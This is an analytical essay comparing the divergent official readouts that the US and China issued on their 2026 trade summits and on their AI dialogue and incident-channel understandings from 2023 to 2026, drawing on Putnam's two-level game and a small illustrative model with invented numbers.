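# Deliberately Divergent Official Readouts and AI Agreements Between Rival States

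## What is a readout, and how can two of them differ?

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting or call with another government. Diplomats and press officers write it, often within hours, and the other government has no say over the wording unless it is offered one. When American and Chinese leaders meet, each government publishes its own readout, and the two seldom match. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that they can seem to describe two separate meetings because each side emphasizes what matters to its constituencies at home. Since 2023, the two governments' accounts of their talks about artificial intelligence have differed in the same way. This raises the question of whether a promise to restrain dangerous uses of AI can hold while each side gives its public a different version of it. Answering that requires some vocabulary and a way to sort the differences.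 Trade is a good place to learn both because goods such as soybeans can be counted.

A fact sheet is a list of what a meeting produced. The White House released one, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days after Trump left Beijing in May 2026. Its subtitle promises results for American workers, farmers and industry, so it was almost certainly written for Americans. In China, the foreign ministry publishes accounts of the leaders' talks, while the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, publishes trade results as a spokesperson's answer to a question. Xinhua, the state news agency, carries official accounts in Chinese and English, so the same message has to serve readers at home and abroad.

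A joint communiqué is a single text, written for both publics, that the two governments negotiate and issue together. It can record disagreement as well as agreement. The United States and China have issued three, which still govern how they talk about Taiwan. Parallel unilateral statements are separate declarations in which each state announces its own restraint, timed or worded to match the other's, without a signed agreement. Each government drafts its own, partly for its public and partly for the rival government.

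Negotiators use constructive ambiguity when they leave a phrase open on purpose so that each side can accept it under its own reading. It is a feature of the wording rather than a type of document, so it can appear in a joint communiqué or in a phrase that two separate readouts share.

### Five kinds of difference

Divergent readouts, meaning separate official accounts of the same meeting that differ in content, wording or emphasis, can part ways in five ways.

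- Omission: one account leaves out what the other includes. After a trade call on November 6, 2026, US officials said they had pressed Beijing on farm purchases and rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Neither subject appears in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), where the only complaint is China's, about US restrictions.
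- Emphasis: both accounts include an item and give it different weight. The White House called two new boards, one for trade and one for investment, the "cornerstone" of the May deal. MOFCOM put them second in a list of five.
- Terminology: the two sides use different names for one thing, or one name for different things. What Washington advertised as "Historic Deals," MOFCOM called "preliminary outcomes."
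- Translation: the gap opens between language versions. The Chinese text of Xinhua's *Wang Yi Briefs Media on China-US Heads-of-State Meeting and Its Consensus* has the foreign minister describing a 新定位, or "new positioning," for the relationship. The official English, in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026), has "new vision."
- Contradiction: the accounts cannot both be right about what somebody promised. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" export controls on rare earths. Half a year later a Chinese official described those controls as lawful and in operation, in Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry elaborates on outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade consultations* (2026).

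### Framing and commitment

Whether a difference between two accounts harms the agreement depends on whether it affects the operative commitment or only the framing. The operative commitment is what a state has undertaken to do or not do. The framing is the name, motive and political meaning the government gives that commitment in public. Two accounts can differ in many places without harm if only the framing differs, but a single difference over the commitment can wreck the agreement.

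One can check whether two readouts differ in substance by asking what conduct each would require if it were accurate. If both require the same conduct, they differ only in framing, however far apart the language. For example, the White House wrote that China had approved "an initial purchase of 200" Boeing jets and presented this as a win for American manufacturing. Xinhua reported that China would buy 200 in line with its transport needs and commercial principles. The White House was promoting American jobs and Beijing was denying that it had been pressured, but in both accounts China buys 200 aircraft.

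The two accounts of the same item also differ by omission. In the Chinese account, the United States guarantees a sufficient supply of engines and spare parts. The White House fact sheet does not mention engines. If Washington later held engines back, Beijing could call it a breach, and Washington could truthfully reply that it had never published such a promise. A reader can tell whether an omission is trivial or serious only by asking what the missing line would have obliged someone to do.

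### The May 2026 summit, item by item

The table compares the White House fact sheet with the statements that Chinese ministries and officials made between May 14 and July 2, 2026.

| Item | Washington's account | Beijing's account | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | At least $17 billion a year through 2028 | No figure; later a "guiding target" | Omission, then contradiction |
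| Boeing aircraft | 200 | 200, but no number until May 20 | None, after a delay |
| Engines and parts | Nothing | US guarantees the supply | Omission |
| Tariff cuts | Nothing | Talks on cuts covering $30 billion or more of goods on each side | Omission |
| Rare earths | China will address US concerns about shortages | Nothing until May 20; then a defense of lawful controls | Omission, then emphasis |
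| Trade and investment boards | "Cornerstone" of the agreement | Second of five outcomes | Emphasis |
| North Korea | Shared goal of denuclearization | An exchange of views on the Korean Peninsula | Omission |
| Iran | No nuclear weapon, an open Strait of Hormuz, no tolls | An exchange of views; the foreign minister later called for reopening the strait | Omission |
| Taiwan | Nothing | "The most important issue" | Omission |
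| "Strategic stability" | Rests on fairness and reciprocity | Four-part definition | Terminology |

The farm purchases have caused the most trouble. Pieder (2026), in *Trump struck a deal for China to buy $17B a year*, cites a Reuters estimate that they would raise American farm exports to China from $8 billion in 2025 to between $28 billion and $30 billion a year. Beijing never repeated the $17 billion figure. When Pieder's news service asked the Chinese embassy to confirm it, a spokesperson left out both the figure and the time frame. A day later, a ministry spokesperson mentioned "guiding targets," in Xinhua's *China, U.S. work together to expand agricultural trade cooperation* (2026). On July 2, a questioner asked the commerce ministry directly about the $17 billion, and MOFCOM (2026) replied that the two sides had set a guiding target and that businesses would trade according to demand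 and market conditions.

That reply turned an omission into a contradiction, because a state can hardly fail to meet a $17 billion purchase target that it leaves to companies and the market. By November US officials were demanding that China honor its commitments immediately. China's commerce ministry, as AsiaOne reported, said it was open to buying more only if both sides carried out their tariff cuts, which the White House's May text does not mention. The US version was also incomplete. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's reporting that nobody outside knew exactly what the $17 billion covered, or how much of it was due in the first, prorated year.

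A government may keep a pledge that it will not confirm, as China's soybean purchases show. Washington announced a separate soybean commitment after the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Dim Sums (2026), a blog on Chinese farm trade, noted in May that China had never acknowledged it. Yet by mid-November 2026, according to the Bloomberg report in Good, China was close to buying the year's 25 million tons. One plausible reason is that the 25-million-ton target was clear whether or not Beijing stated it publicly. Another is that Beijing tied its other farm purchases to tariff cuts that were still pending. Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations.

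Several items appear only in Washington's account, and most are of a different kind. The White House's first readout, posted on X while the summit was still under way, had even more of them. Raw Story's *'Tale of two readouts'* cites a Politico reporter who counted five subjects missing from the Chinese text: Chinese investment in the United States, fentanyl, the Strait of Hormuz, Chinese purchases of American oil, and an agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. A line such as the one on Iran records a shared opinion and doesn't commit China to do anything by a certain date. Beijing can therefore let it stand without taking on an obligation, and the difference remains one of framing until Washington uses the line to ask for help.

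"Constructive strategic stability" is harder to classify because both governments used the phrase. The White House fact sheet describes a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" and does not define the phrase further. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), gave it four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and a peace both sides can expect to last. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, a comparison for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Washington often uses the term to mean risk reduction between rivals, while Beijing also means respect for its "core interests," Taiwan above all. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity," which describes its effect. It was constructive ambiguity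 in the strict sense only if the negotiators left the phrase open on purpose, and her comparison does not establish that they did.

The phrase may also be more than framing. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the United States, by adopting the phrase, has in effect agreed to hold off on new tariffs, export controls and arms sales to Taiwan. The wording has since changed slightly. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi described the relationship as resting on "respect, fairness and reciprocity," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The White House had used "fairness" and "reciprocity" in May. Beijing added "respect," which it had asked for on Taiwan. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for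 the relationship, which will either specify what the phrase requires of them or leave it undefined.

### Design, accident or spin

Two readouts may differ because the governments chose to differ, because of an accident, or because one side oversold. Accidental differences are common, and many become apparent with time. Xinhua wrote "trade council" where the commerce ministry's English had "board of trade," a difference that doesn't affect policy. China's first trade statement mentioned aircraft without a number, and the figure of 200 was published four days later. By May 21, CISTEC, a Japanese center that advises on export controls, was on the second revision of its side-by-side table of the two accounts, *米中首脳会談の概要* (2026), which added Beijing's newest explanation and marked the main changes in red. Anyone who had classified the differences on May 17 would have got several wrong.

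The best evidence that two readouts differ on purpose is an exchange of drafts. If each government showed the other its text beforehand and neither objected, both accepted the difference. Neither government's account of the May summit mentions an exchange. The shared phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Beijing published it three days before the White House released its fact sheet, so American staff could have copied it.

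Failure to correct the other side is weaker evidence, but much easier to find. On May 18 the state broadcaster CCTV asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it could confirm the White House's line on denuclearizing North Korea. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026*, Guo answers that China's policy shows "continuity and consistency," which neither confirms nor denies the line. Since the question came from a state outlet, the ministry was probably prepared for it, and it could easily have objected. But a government may also leave an inaccurate claim uncorrected because a quarrel three days after a summit would do more harm.

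Occasionally an official says openly that the difference is acceptable, which settles the question, at least for that official's government. On Taiwan, a remark in May by Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, pointed toward spin instead. He played down Xi's warning as Chinese state media had reported it and suggested that the tone in the room might have been milder, according to Farm Futures' *U.S. expects China to commit billions for American farm goods, Greer says*. He was politely implying that the Chinese side had exaggerated.

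The remaining sign of a deliberate difference is repetition, and it is the most telling sign for farm goods. In November 2025, when asked for the soybean provisions of the Busan deal, MOFCOM (2025) referred to an earlier statement and gave none. Washington announced a separate $17 billion pledge in May 2026, and through July the ministry put no dollar figure on farm purchases. The Chinese account of the November 6 call did not mention farm goods. An oversight might explain one vague answer, but it is unlikely to explain the same vagueness about two different pledges. Beijing's silence therefore looks deliberate, but that does not show that the two governments agreed to differ. After the November call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that he had stressed "the importance of China fully and immediately honoring its commitments." An official who had agreed to live with a difference would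 not normally talk about it that way, though farmers were also part of Bessent's audience.

All of this is inference, because governments seldom document why they worded a readout as they did, and outsiders who work from the texts disagree. Gabriel Wildau, an analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, considered the gaps on agriculture, tariffs and rare earths minor. He told NPR, in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit*, that Beijing "most likely" wanted its purchases to look like a response to real demand and not an arbitrary quota. Pieder reports a simpler theory from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat on the Senate Agriculture Committee, who said Trump has a long history of misrepresenting what he brings home. The texts that the two governments published in May fit both Wildau's reading, in which Beijing made a promise and disguised it, and Schiff's, in which Beijing may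 have made no promise.

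## How have Washington and Beijing described their AI understandings?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, Washington and Beijing issued statements on AI in connection with six meetings. Apart from one date, the statements contain no figures, thresholds or penalties, so a comparison has to rely on their wording, sometimes down to a preposition.

In the table below, "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the name the Trump administration adopted for AI in September 2026. 人工智能 is the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence.

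| Meeting | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | A need to address the risks of advanced AI, through government talks | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI (人工智能政府间对话) |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risk and safety; concern about misuse, including by China | Talks on AI risk and global governance; objection to US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
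| Beijing, May 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks of an AI dialogue | The foreign ministry confirms it on May 19 |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI Dialogue, next exchange "by" November; channel for SI incidents; both leaders agreed on the term | AI Dialogue, next exchange "in" November; channel for AI incidents; Beijing "respects" the US term |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, the week before: a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents | Xi calls for coordination on AI safety risks and for human control |

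### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023. The White House wrote in its readout that the leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the two governments. China's foreign ministry wrote that the two sides had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and listed it with other areas for cooperation such as counternarcotics. Under both accounts the two governments must send officials to a meeting, but only the White House described the meeting's purpose as addressing the risks of AI.

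American and Chinese officials met once for dedicated talks on AI, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Both governments called the talks constructive, but each also raised complaints in its own statement. The White House raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC." The Chinese foreign ministry objected to American restrictions on and "suppression" (打压) of China's AI sector, meaning chiefly export controls on chips, and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

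The ministry's Chinese summary gave the third topic of the talks as 各自关切的其他问题, other matters of concern to each side. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, an article from Tsinghua University's security studies center, translates this as "issues of mutual concern," which presents the two sides' separate concerns as shared. Sun considers Geneva a cautious but meaningful step because it put AI on the standing agenda between the two governments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, say the Geneva meeting stalled and that each side should therefore pair senior officials with technical experts next time. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

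The two accounts matched most closely after Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024. The White House wrote that the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," and Beijing's account included the same commitment. Both governments also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI and noted that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI that year.

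Washington gave up little at Lima. It had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy, and in May 2024 an American arms control official had publicly asked China and Russia to match that promise. So China was the side that changed its position. Two governments working in two languages seldom arrive at such a specific sentence by chance, so they very likely exchanged drafts.

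The Lima sentence is also narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the software that might detect an attack or suggest a target. Its wording, "affirmed the need," is weaker than "will." None of the eight points Beijing published after the September 2026 summit mentions nuclear decisions. Xi now speaks of keeping AI as a whole under human control, which is much broader and much harder to check.

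### Beijing, May 2026

Washington and Beijing gave AI little space in their accounts of their talks during the first year of Trump's second term. In China's account of the Busan meeting in October 2025, Xi named AI as one of several fields where the two countries could cooperate. The deal the White House published afterward was about trade.

The May 2026 summit revived the dialogue. Bessent mentioned an AI dialogue first, and Beijing followed on May 19, four days after Trump left. The same order would recur in September. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke in answer to a question at a daily briefing, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, presented his answer as a confirmation of Bessent's remarks. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, and that the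 two "leading AI powers" should promote the technology's development and improve its governance for the good of humanity. His reported answer contains nothing about risk or accidents.

Beijing revived the name used at Woodside, "intergovernmental dialogue," as if the talks had only paused. Bessent has preferred to call the dialogue new. The choice of description does not change what either side has to do, although an administration that dislikes crediting its predecessor has an obvious reason to present the dialogue as new.

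Chinese and American specialists doubted that the May agreement amounted to much. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, discussed the uncertain promise of the new channels. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to limit the dialogue to exchanging technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and to exclude export controls. Beijing has never accepted that exclusion. It complained about technology restrictions in Geneva, and Chinese state media did so again in November 2026.

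### Washington, September 2026

The September understanding emerged publicly over about a week. On the weekend before the summit, the American and Chinese trade teams held talks that also covered AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, much as the Geneva talks had been described. Bessent then said that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal mechanism, with an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents.

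On September 24 a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm the hotline. Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, reported the reply in *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). Guo referred the reporter to what Beijing had already published about the trade talks, and to the department in charge for details. He neither confirmed nor denied the hotline, as he had done with the question on North Korea in May. Two days later Beijing confirmed the substance but called it a "communication channel" (沟通渠道), not a hotline.

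On September 22, two days before the talks, Trump announced at the United Nations that official American documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Walker 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He objects to "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake.

Trump and Xi talked at the White House on September 24. In China's account, which Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026) summarized, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on the technology's risks and gains (风险和收益), work together to prevent its misuse and keep it under human control. In the same account, Trump said AI concerned humanity's future and that he wanted dialogue and more cooperation. In the Chinese text, he uses 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), the term he had just told the United Nations he was dropping.

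The next day Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, a remark that ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) carried from Al Jazeera. Outsiders did not yet know there was more to report. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, said that day that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the incident line beforehand.

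The White House posted its *Fact Sheet* on the state visit (2026) at 11:29 on Friday night, Washington time, which was late Saturday morning in Beijing. Xinhua published its Chinese list, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), at 3:53 that afternoon, Beijing time, and the official English version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), six hours later. The American wording below comes from Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

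| Point | White House | Beijing, official English | Beijing, Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | 人工智能对话 |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" | 同意建立 (agree to establish) |
| Purpose | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" | 风险和惠益 (risks and benefits) |
| Next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" | 将于今年11月举行 (will take place this November) |
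| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 (channel for AI incidents) |
| Term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Nothing | Nothing |

#### The name

The White House used "SI" in place of "AI" throughout and said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term. Beijing's eight points contain no such agreement.

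The Chinese foreign ministry addressed the American wording in a written answer, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), which Xinhua carried at 6:27 on Saturday evening. An unnamed questioner noted that the American side had used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and asked for comment. The ministry replied that, on how to express AI, China "takes the American position seriously and also respects the American wording" (重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法). It added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could talk further and "seek consensus" (寻求共识).

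提法 means a way of putting something, so Beijing was respecting a phrase and conceding nothing about what AI is. The official English in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) goes a little further by calling the term a "U.S. choice," which is hard to reconcile with an agreement between two leaders. Seeking a consensus also suggests that there isn't one yet. The ministry was politely contradicting the White House on whether Xi had agreed, without disputing the word itself.

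"SI incidents" covers the same events as "AI incidents" because the administration uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government's usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes it as the government's preferred term for AI in documents and communications. AI researchers, however, usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far outperform people at almost everything. Under that meaning, the American channel would be far narrower than the Chinese one and would exclude an attack on a hospital network by an ordinary model. A later administration that wanted a narrow channel could still point to the literal meaning, and Beijing could cite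 its own list in response.

#### The date

The American account says a session is to take place "by November," while the Chinese account says "in November." "By November" can mean before the month ends or before it begins. On the first reading, a session on November 15 would seem to satisfy both accounts, while one in October would satisfy only the American account. Sputnik's Chinese service translated the phrase as 11月前, "before November." On that reading the two accounts conflict, because a mid-November session would meet Beijing's date but miss Washington's.

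The same line contains a second difference, with the English texts referring to the next "exchange" and the Chinese to the next 对话, "dialogue." To Yonhap, the American line seemed to refer to the presidents' expected meeting in Shenzhen. If so, a few minutes on AI between Trump and Xi would count as the exchange, but would be harder to describe as a session of the Dialogue that the Chinese sentence had just named.

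#### The incident channel

The two English texts' descriptions of the channel differ by one letter, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese word 事件 doesn't clarify what counts as an incident, since it is a neutral term for an event of almost any size.

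The best available explanation here is haste rather than constructive ambiguity. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, quotes a person connected with the Chinese negotiating team. This person said time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November. The commentary lists what remained open: which events a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. It also calls for the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and to bring more countries into the discussion. This explanation relies on one unnamed source in a state outlet, but it fits the timing, since the AI talks and the summit were less than a week apart.

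The commentary refers to a "next" dialogue, which implies an earlier one, although the two governments only agreed in September to establish the Dialogue. CCTV reported on September 24 that China's commerce ministry had called the pre-summit talks the two sides' "first dialogue" (首次对话) on AI, a title Sun had already given to the Geneva talks. Beijing therefore seems to have restarted the count when AI moved into the trade channel, although its foreign ministry kept using the older name. On September 28 Guo said that China was willing to stay in touch with the United States through 人工智能政府间对话等渠道 ("the intergovernmental dialogue on AI and other channels"), according to Xinhua's Chinese report of the briefing.

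According to Sputnik's Chinese report of the same briefing, Guo was answering a foreign journalist who said that China had long favored a broad, multilateral approach with ethical principles and human control, while Washington wanted something limited to safety and early warning. The journalist said the new mechanism looked more like the American idea and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo did not address the comparison. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, and he called the dialogue with Washington a natural part (应有之义) of building a relationship of strategic stability "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity."

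That last phrase matters because, if the AI dialogue is part of the wider relationship, trouble elsewhere can stop it. Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The American text sets up a channel for AI incidents, and none of the lines Yonhap quotes makes that channel depend on anything else.

### Planned, tolerated or improvised?

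September 2026 suits the tests of deliberateness better than the trade disputes do, because the timing is public and one side commented on the difference.

The three sentences on AI in the White House and Xinhua English lists are almost identical, except that one uses "SI" where the other uses "AI." A line on tolls in international waterways also matches closely. A common draft would explain this, but so would copying, since Xinhua's English list appeared more than ten hours after the White House's. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), an English bulletin published between its Chinese and English lists, makes copying slightly more plausible. The bulletin's wording is looser, with "the next round" for "the next exchange." Its writer was probably translating from the Chinese, while the writer of the final list had the American phrasing, or an agreed English text, available.

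A common draft seems more likely. Beijing's list has eight points on subjects from Iran to pandas, and China's bureaucracy doesn't usually assemble the results of a presidential visit in four hours from the other side's press release. Xi had also mentioned AI's risks together with its benefits during the talks, before either government published a list. But nobody has released a draft, so this is an inference.

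If there was a common draft, it very probably used the term "AI", because the trade teams discussed AI on the weekend of September 19 and 20 and Trump didn't announce the new name until September 22. American staff would then have had to replace the term in a mostly finished text. Trump's own post also suggests improvisation. Its phrase "seemed to like" describes a casual reaction, which by that night had become an agreement between heads of state.

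Beijing clearly tolerates the difference in names. The ministry gives its regular briefings on weekdays, but it chose to issue a written answer on a Saturday evening, seven hours after the White House posted its text. It openly accepted that Washington would use another name, when it could have denied that Xi agreed or stayed silent, as it did for months on the $17 billion in farm goods. This is the clearest evidence of a tolerated difference in any of the six meetings. Each side has since kept its own term. Washington has its executive order, and Chinese officials still say 人工智能.

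So Washington improvised the name and Beijing tolerated it. I would not draw the same conclusion about the difference between "by" and "in", because no official on either side has explained it and a drafting slip is enough to explain it.

### November 2026: Bessent's speech and Shenzhen

Bessent gave Washington's fullest public description of the understanding on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he announced a new dialogue. Sputnik's Chinese version, which includes more of the speech, translates the same words as 新一轮, "a new round," which makes the dialogue sound like a continuation. He said the two countries had begun it at Trump's direction to protect both from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings, and were building a direct channel so that either could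 promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. He also wanted the two powers to show that they could compete while leading responsibly.

Bessent's word "serious" sets a rough threshold for using the channel, which neither government's September text does. He also described its use more concretely, as one government warning the other, while the September texts promise only "communication." EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models, and that the governments plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. That would be a real addition to the September terms, but it rests on a brief item from a minor business site, and Beijing has not affirmed any such plan.

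An editorial in the state-run *China Daily* (2026) answered two days later. It welcomed dialogue as a way to manage risk and accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It also applied Beijing's formula for "strategic stability" to AI. A newspaper editorial is not a government statement, but the foreign ministry made the same complaint in Geneva.

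Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account, which Xinhua published the same day, mentions AI in a single sentence. In it, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that the technology always remains under human control. The account attributes remarks to Trump on the relationship and on Taiwan but none on AI, though in September Beijing had quoted him in favor of an AI dialogue. The Shenzhen account also leaves out the Dialogue, the incident channel and any date.

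The phrase "minimum guardrails," which press reports attached to the meeting, does not appear in the Chinese account either. It most likely came from an American briefing or a reporter's paraphrase. Beijing has not adopted the phrase, so its use in the press does not show that the two governments agreed to it.

Whether the Dialogue met in November is unclear. On November 24 the Chinese magazine Caixin published a column, Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, which proposes that the talks move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Its photo caption still described the next dialogue as set for November and gave no sign that a session had taken place. If none took place by the end of the month, both governments missed the one date they had published, unless they count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the "exchange."

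### What both sides have affirmed

Four items appear in both governments' accounts in matching or nearly matching words:

- Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and military AI calls for prudence (Lima, 2024).
- The two governments will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, under whichever name.
- They will set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.
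- The next exchange belongs to November 2026, give or take a preposition.

Only Washington has said that Xi agreed to the term "super intelligence," that the channel includes a hotline, and that the channel is meant to carry warnings of serious incidents. Washington alone has also mentioned a plan to exchange testing practices, which may not be firm, and an American complaint in Geneva about China's misuse of AI.

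Beijing's separate list includes more statements of principle. Only China's accounts call for all AI to remain under human control, give the United Nations the leading role in governing it, and describe the bilateral dialogue as part of "strategic stability." Only China's accounts link AI to American technology restrictions. None of these positions contradicts the American texts, but those on strategic stability and technology restrictions give Beijing grounds to suspend the dialogue, and Washington has never acknowledged those grounds.

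## Why would two governments choose different descriptions?

A leader who makes a deal with a rival has to satisfy both the rival and the people at home who could block it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game, and the simplest explanation of why two governments describe the same deal differently starts from it.

A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of all deals that would get enough support at home in a straight yes-or-no vote. The vote can be hypothetical, because Putnam counts as ratification any process, formal or informal, through which legislators, ministries, industries, soldiers or the general public must endorse a deal or carry it out. Autocracies have win-sets too, and Putnam mentions Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. For an AI deal in Beijing, the security ministries and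 the party leadership probably matter more than ordinary newspaper readers.

Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Putnam draws this as a line with one country's favorite outcome at each end. If one country's win-set shrinks a little, the deals that remain possible are better for that country on average, which is why negotiators like to say they could never get a proposal accepted at home. If it shrinks too far, no deal is possible. Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements on the Falklands before their war, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

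Putnam assumes that both countries must ratify the identical agreement, so a change by one side counts as a rejection unless the other side approves it. That exception leaves room for divergent readouts. Two governments can keep the operative commitment fixed and let each other rewrite the framing, which lets them satisfy two publics that would never accept the same text. Beijing gave this kind of approval in September 2026, when it said in a written answer that it "respects" Washington's name for AI. Putnam expected governments to tolerate some difference between their rhetoric at home and abroad, but he noted that "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't," so the commitment itself has to be the same in both places.

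The energy prices were part of a bargain that Western and Japanese leaders struck in Bonn in 1978. Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to try for 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus but acted reluctant in public to the end. The governments kept nearly every pledge. Schmidt's public account misled Germans about his motives, but not about what Germany would spend.

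Negotiators have good reason to help each other in this way, since each wants the deal to win approval in the other's capital. Governments are therefore likely to leave a rival's boasts alone when the boasts do them no harm. Each government is also likely to remove signs of foreign pressure from its own text. Putnam suggests that such pressure is more likely to cause a backlash when people at home see its source as an adversary. That would explain why Xinhua attributed China's Boeing order to the country's own transport needs.

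This explanation is hard to apply to any particular readout, though. A small win-set helps in bargaining, so a negotiator gains by exaggerating how little his public will accept, and the other side can seldom check. Putnam adds that this claim is less credible from a dictatorship's diplomats than from a democracy's. If Chinese negotiators say that opinion at home requires different words, American negotiators have some reason to suspect that Beijing just prefers those words.

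### An illustrative model

This model uses invented numbers and only illustrates when two texts are worth having. It places the possible descriptions of an AI arrangement with fixed duties on a line from 0 to 1. At 0, the arrangement is a technical safety measure unconnected to anything else between the two countries. At 1, it is part of the whole relationship and depends on all the rest. In the model, the American public accepts descriptions from 0 to 0.4, and the Chinese public accepts those from 0.6 to 1. No single text satisfies both publics, but each would accept its own text if the American one were at 0.4 and the Chinese one at 0.6.

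Let V be what the restraint is worth to each government in a year without a dispute over what the arrangement means. Let L be what each loses in a year with such a dispute, and let p be the chance of such a year. The average yearly value to each is (1 − p)V − pL, which is above zero when p is below V/(V + L). With V = 10 and L = 30, the limit is 10/40, or 25 percent. This assumes that a dispute wipes out the year's benefit as well as causing the loss. If the restraint kept working during the dispute, the limit would be V/L, about 33 percent.

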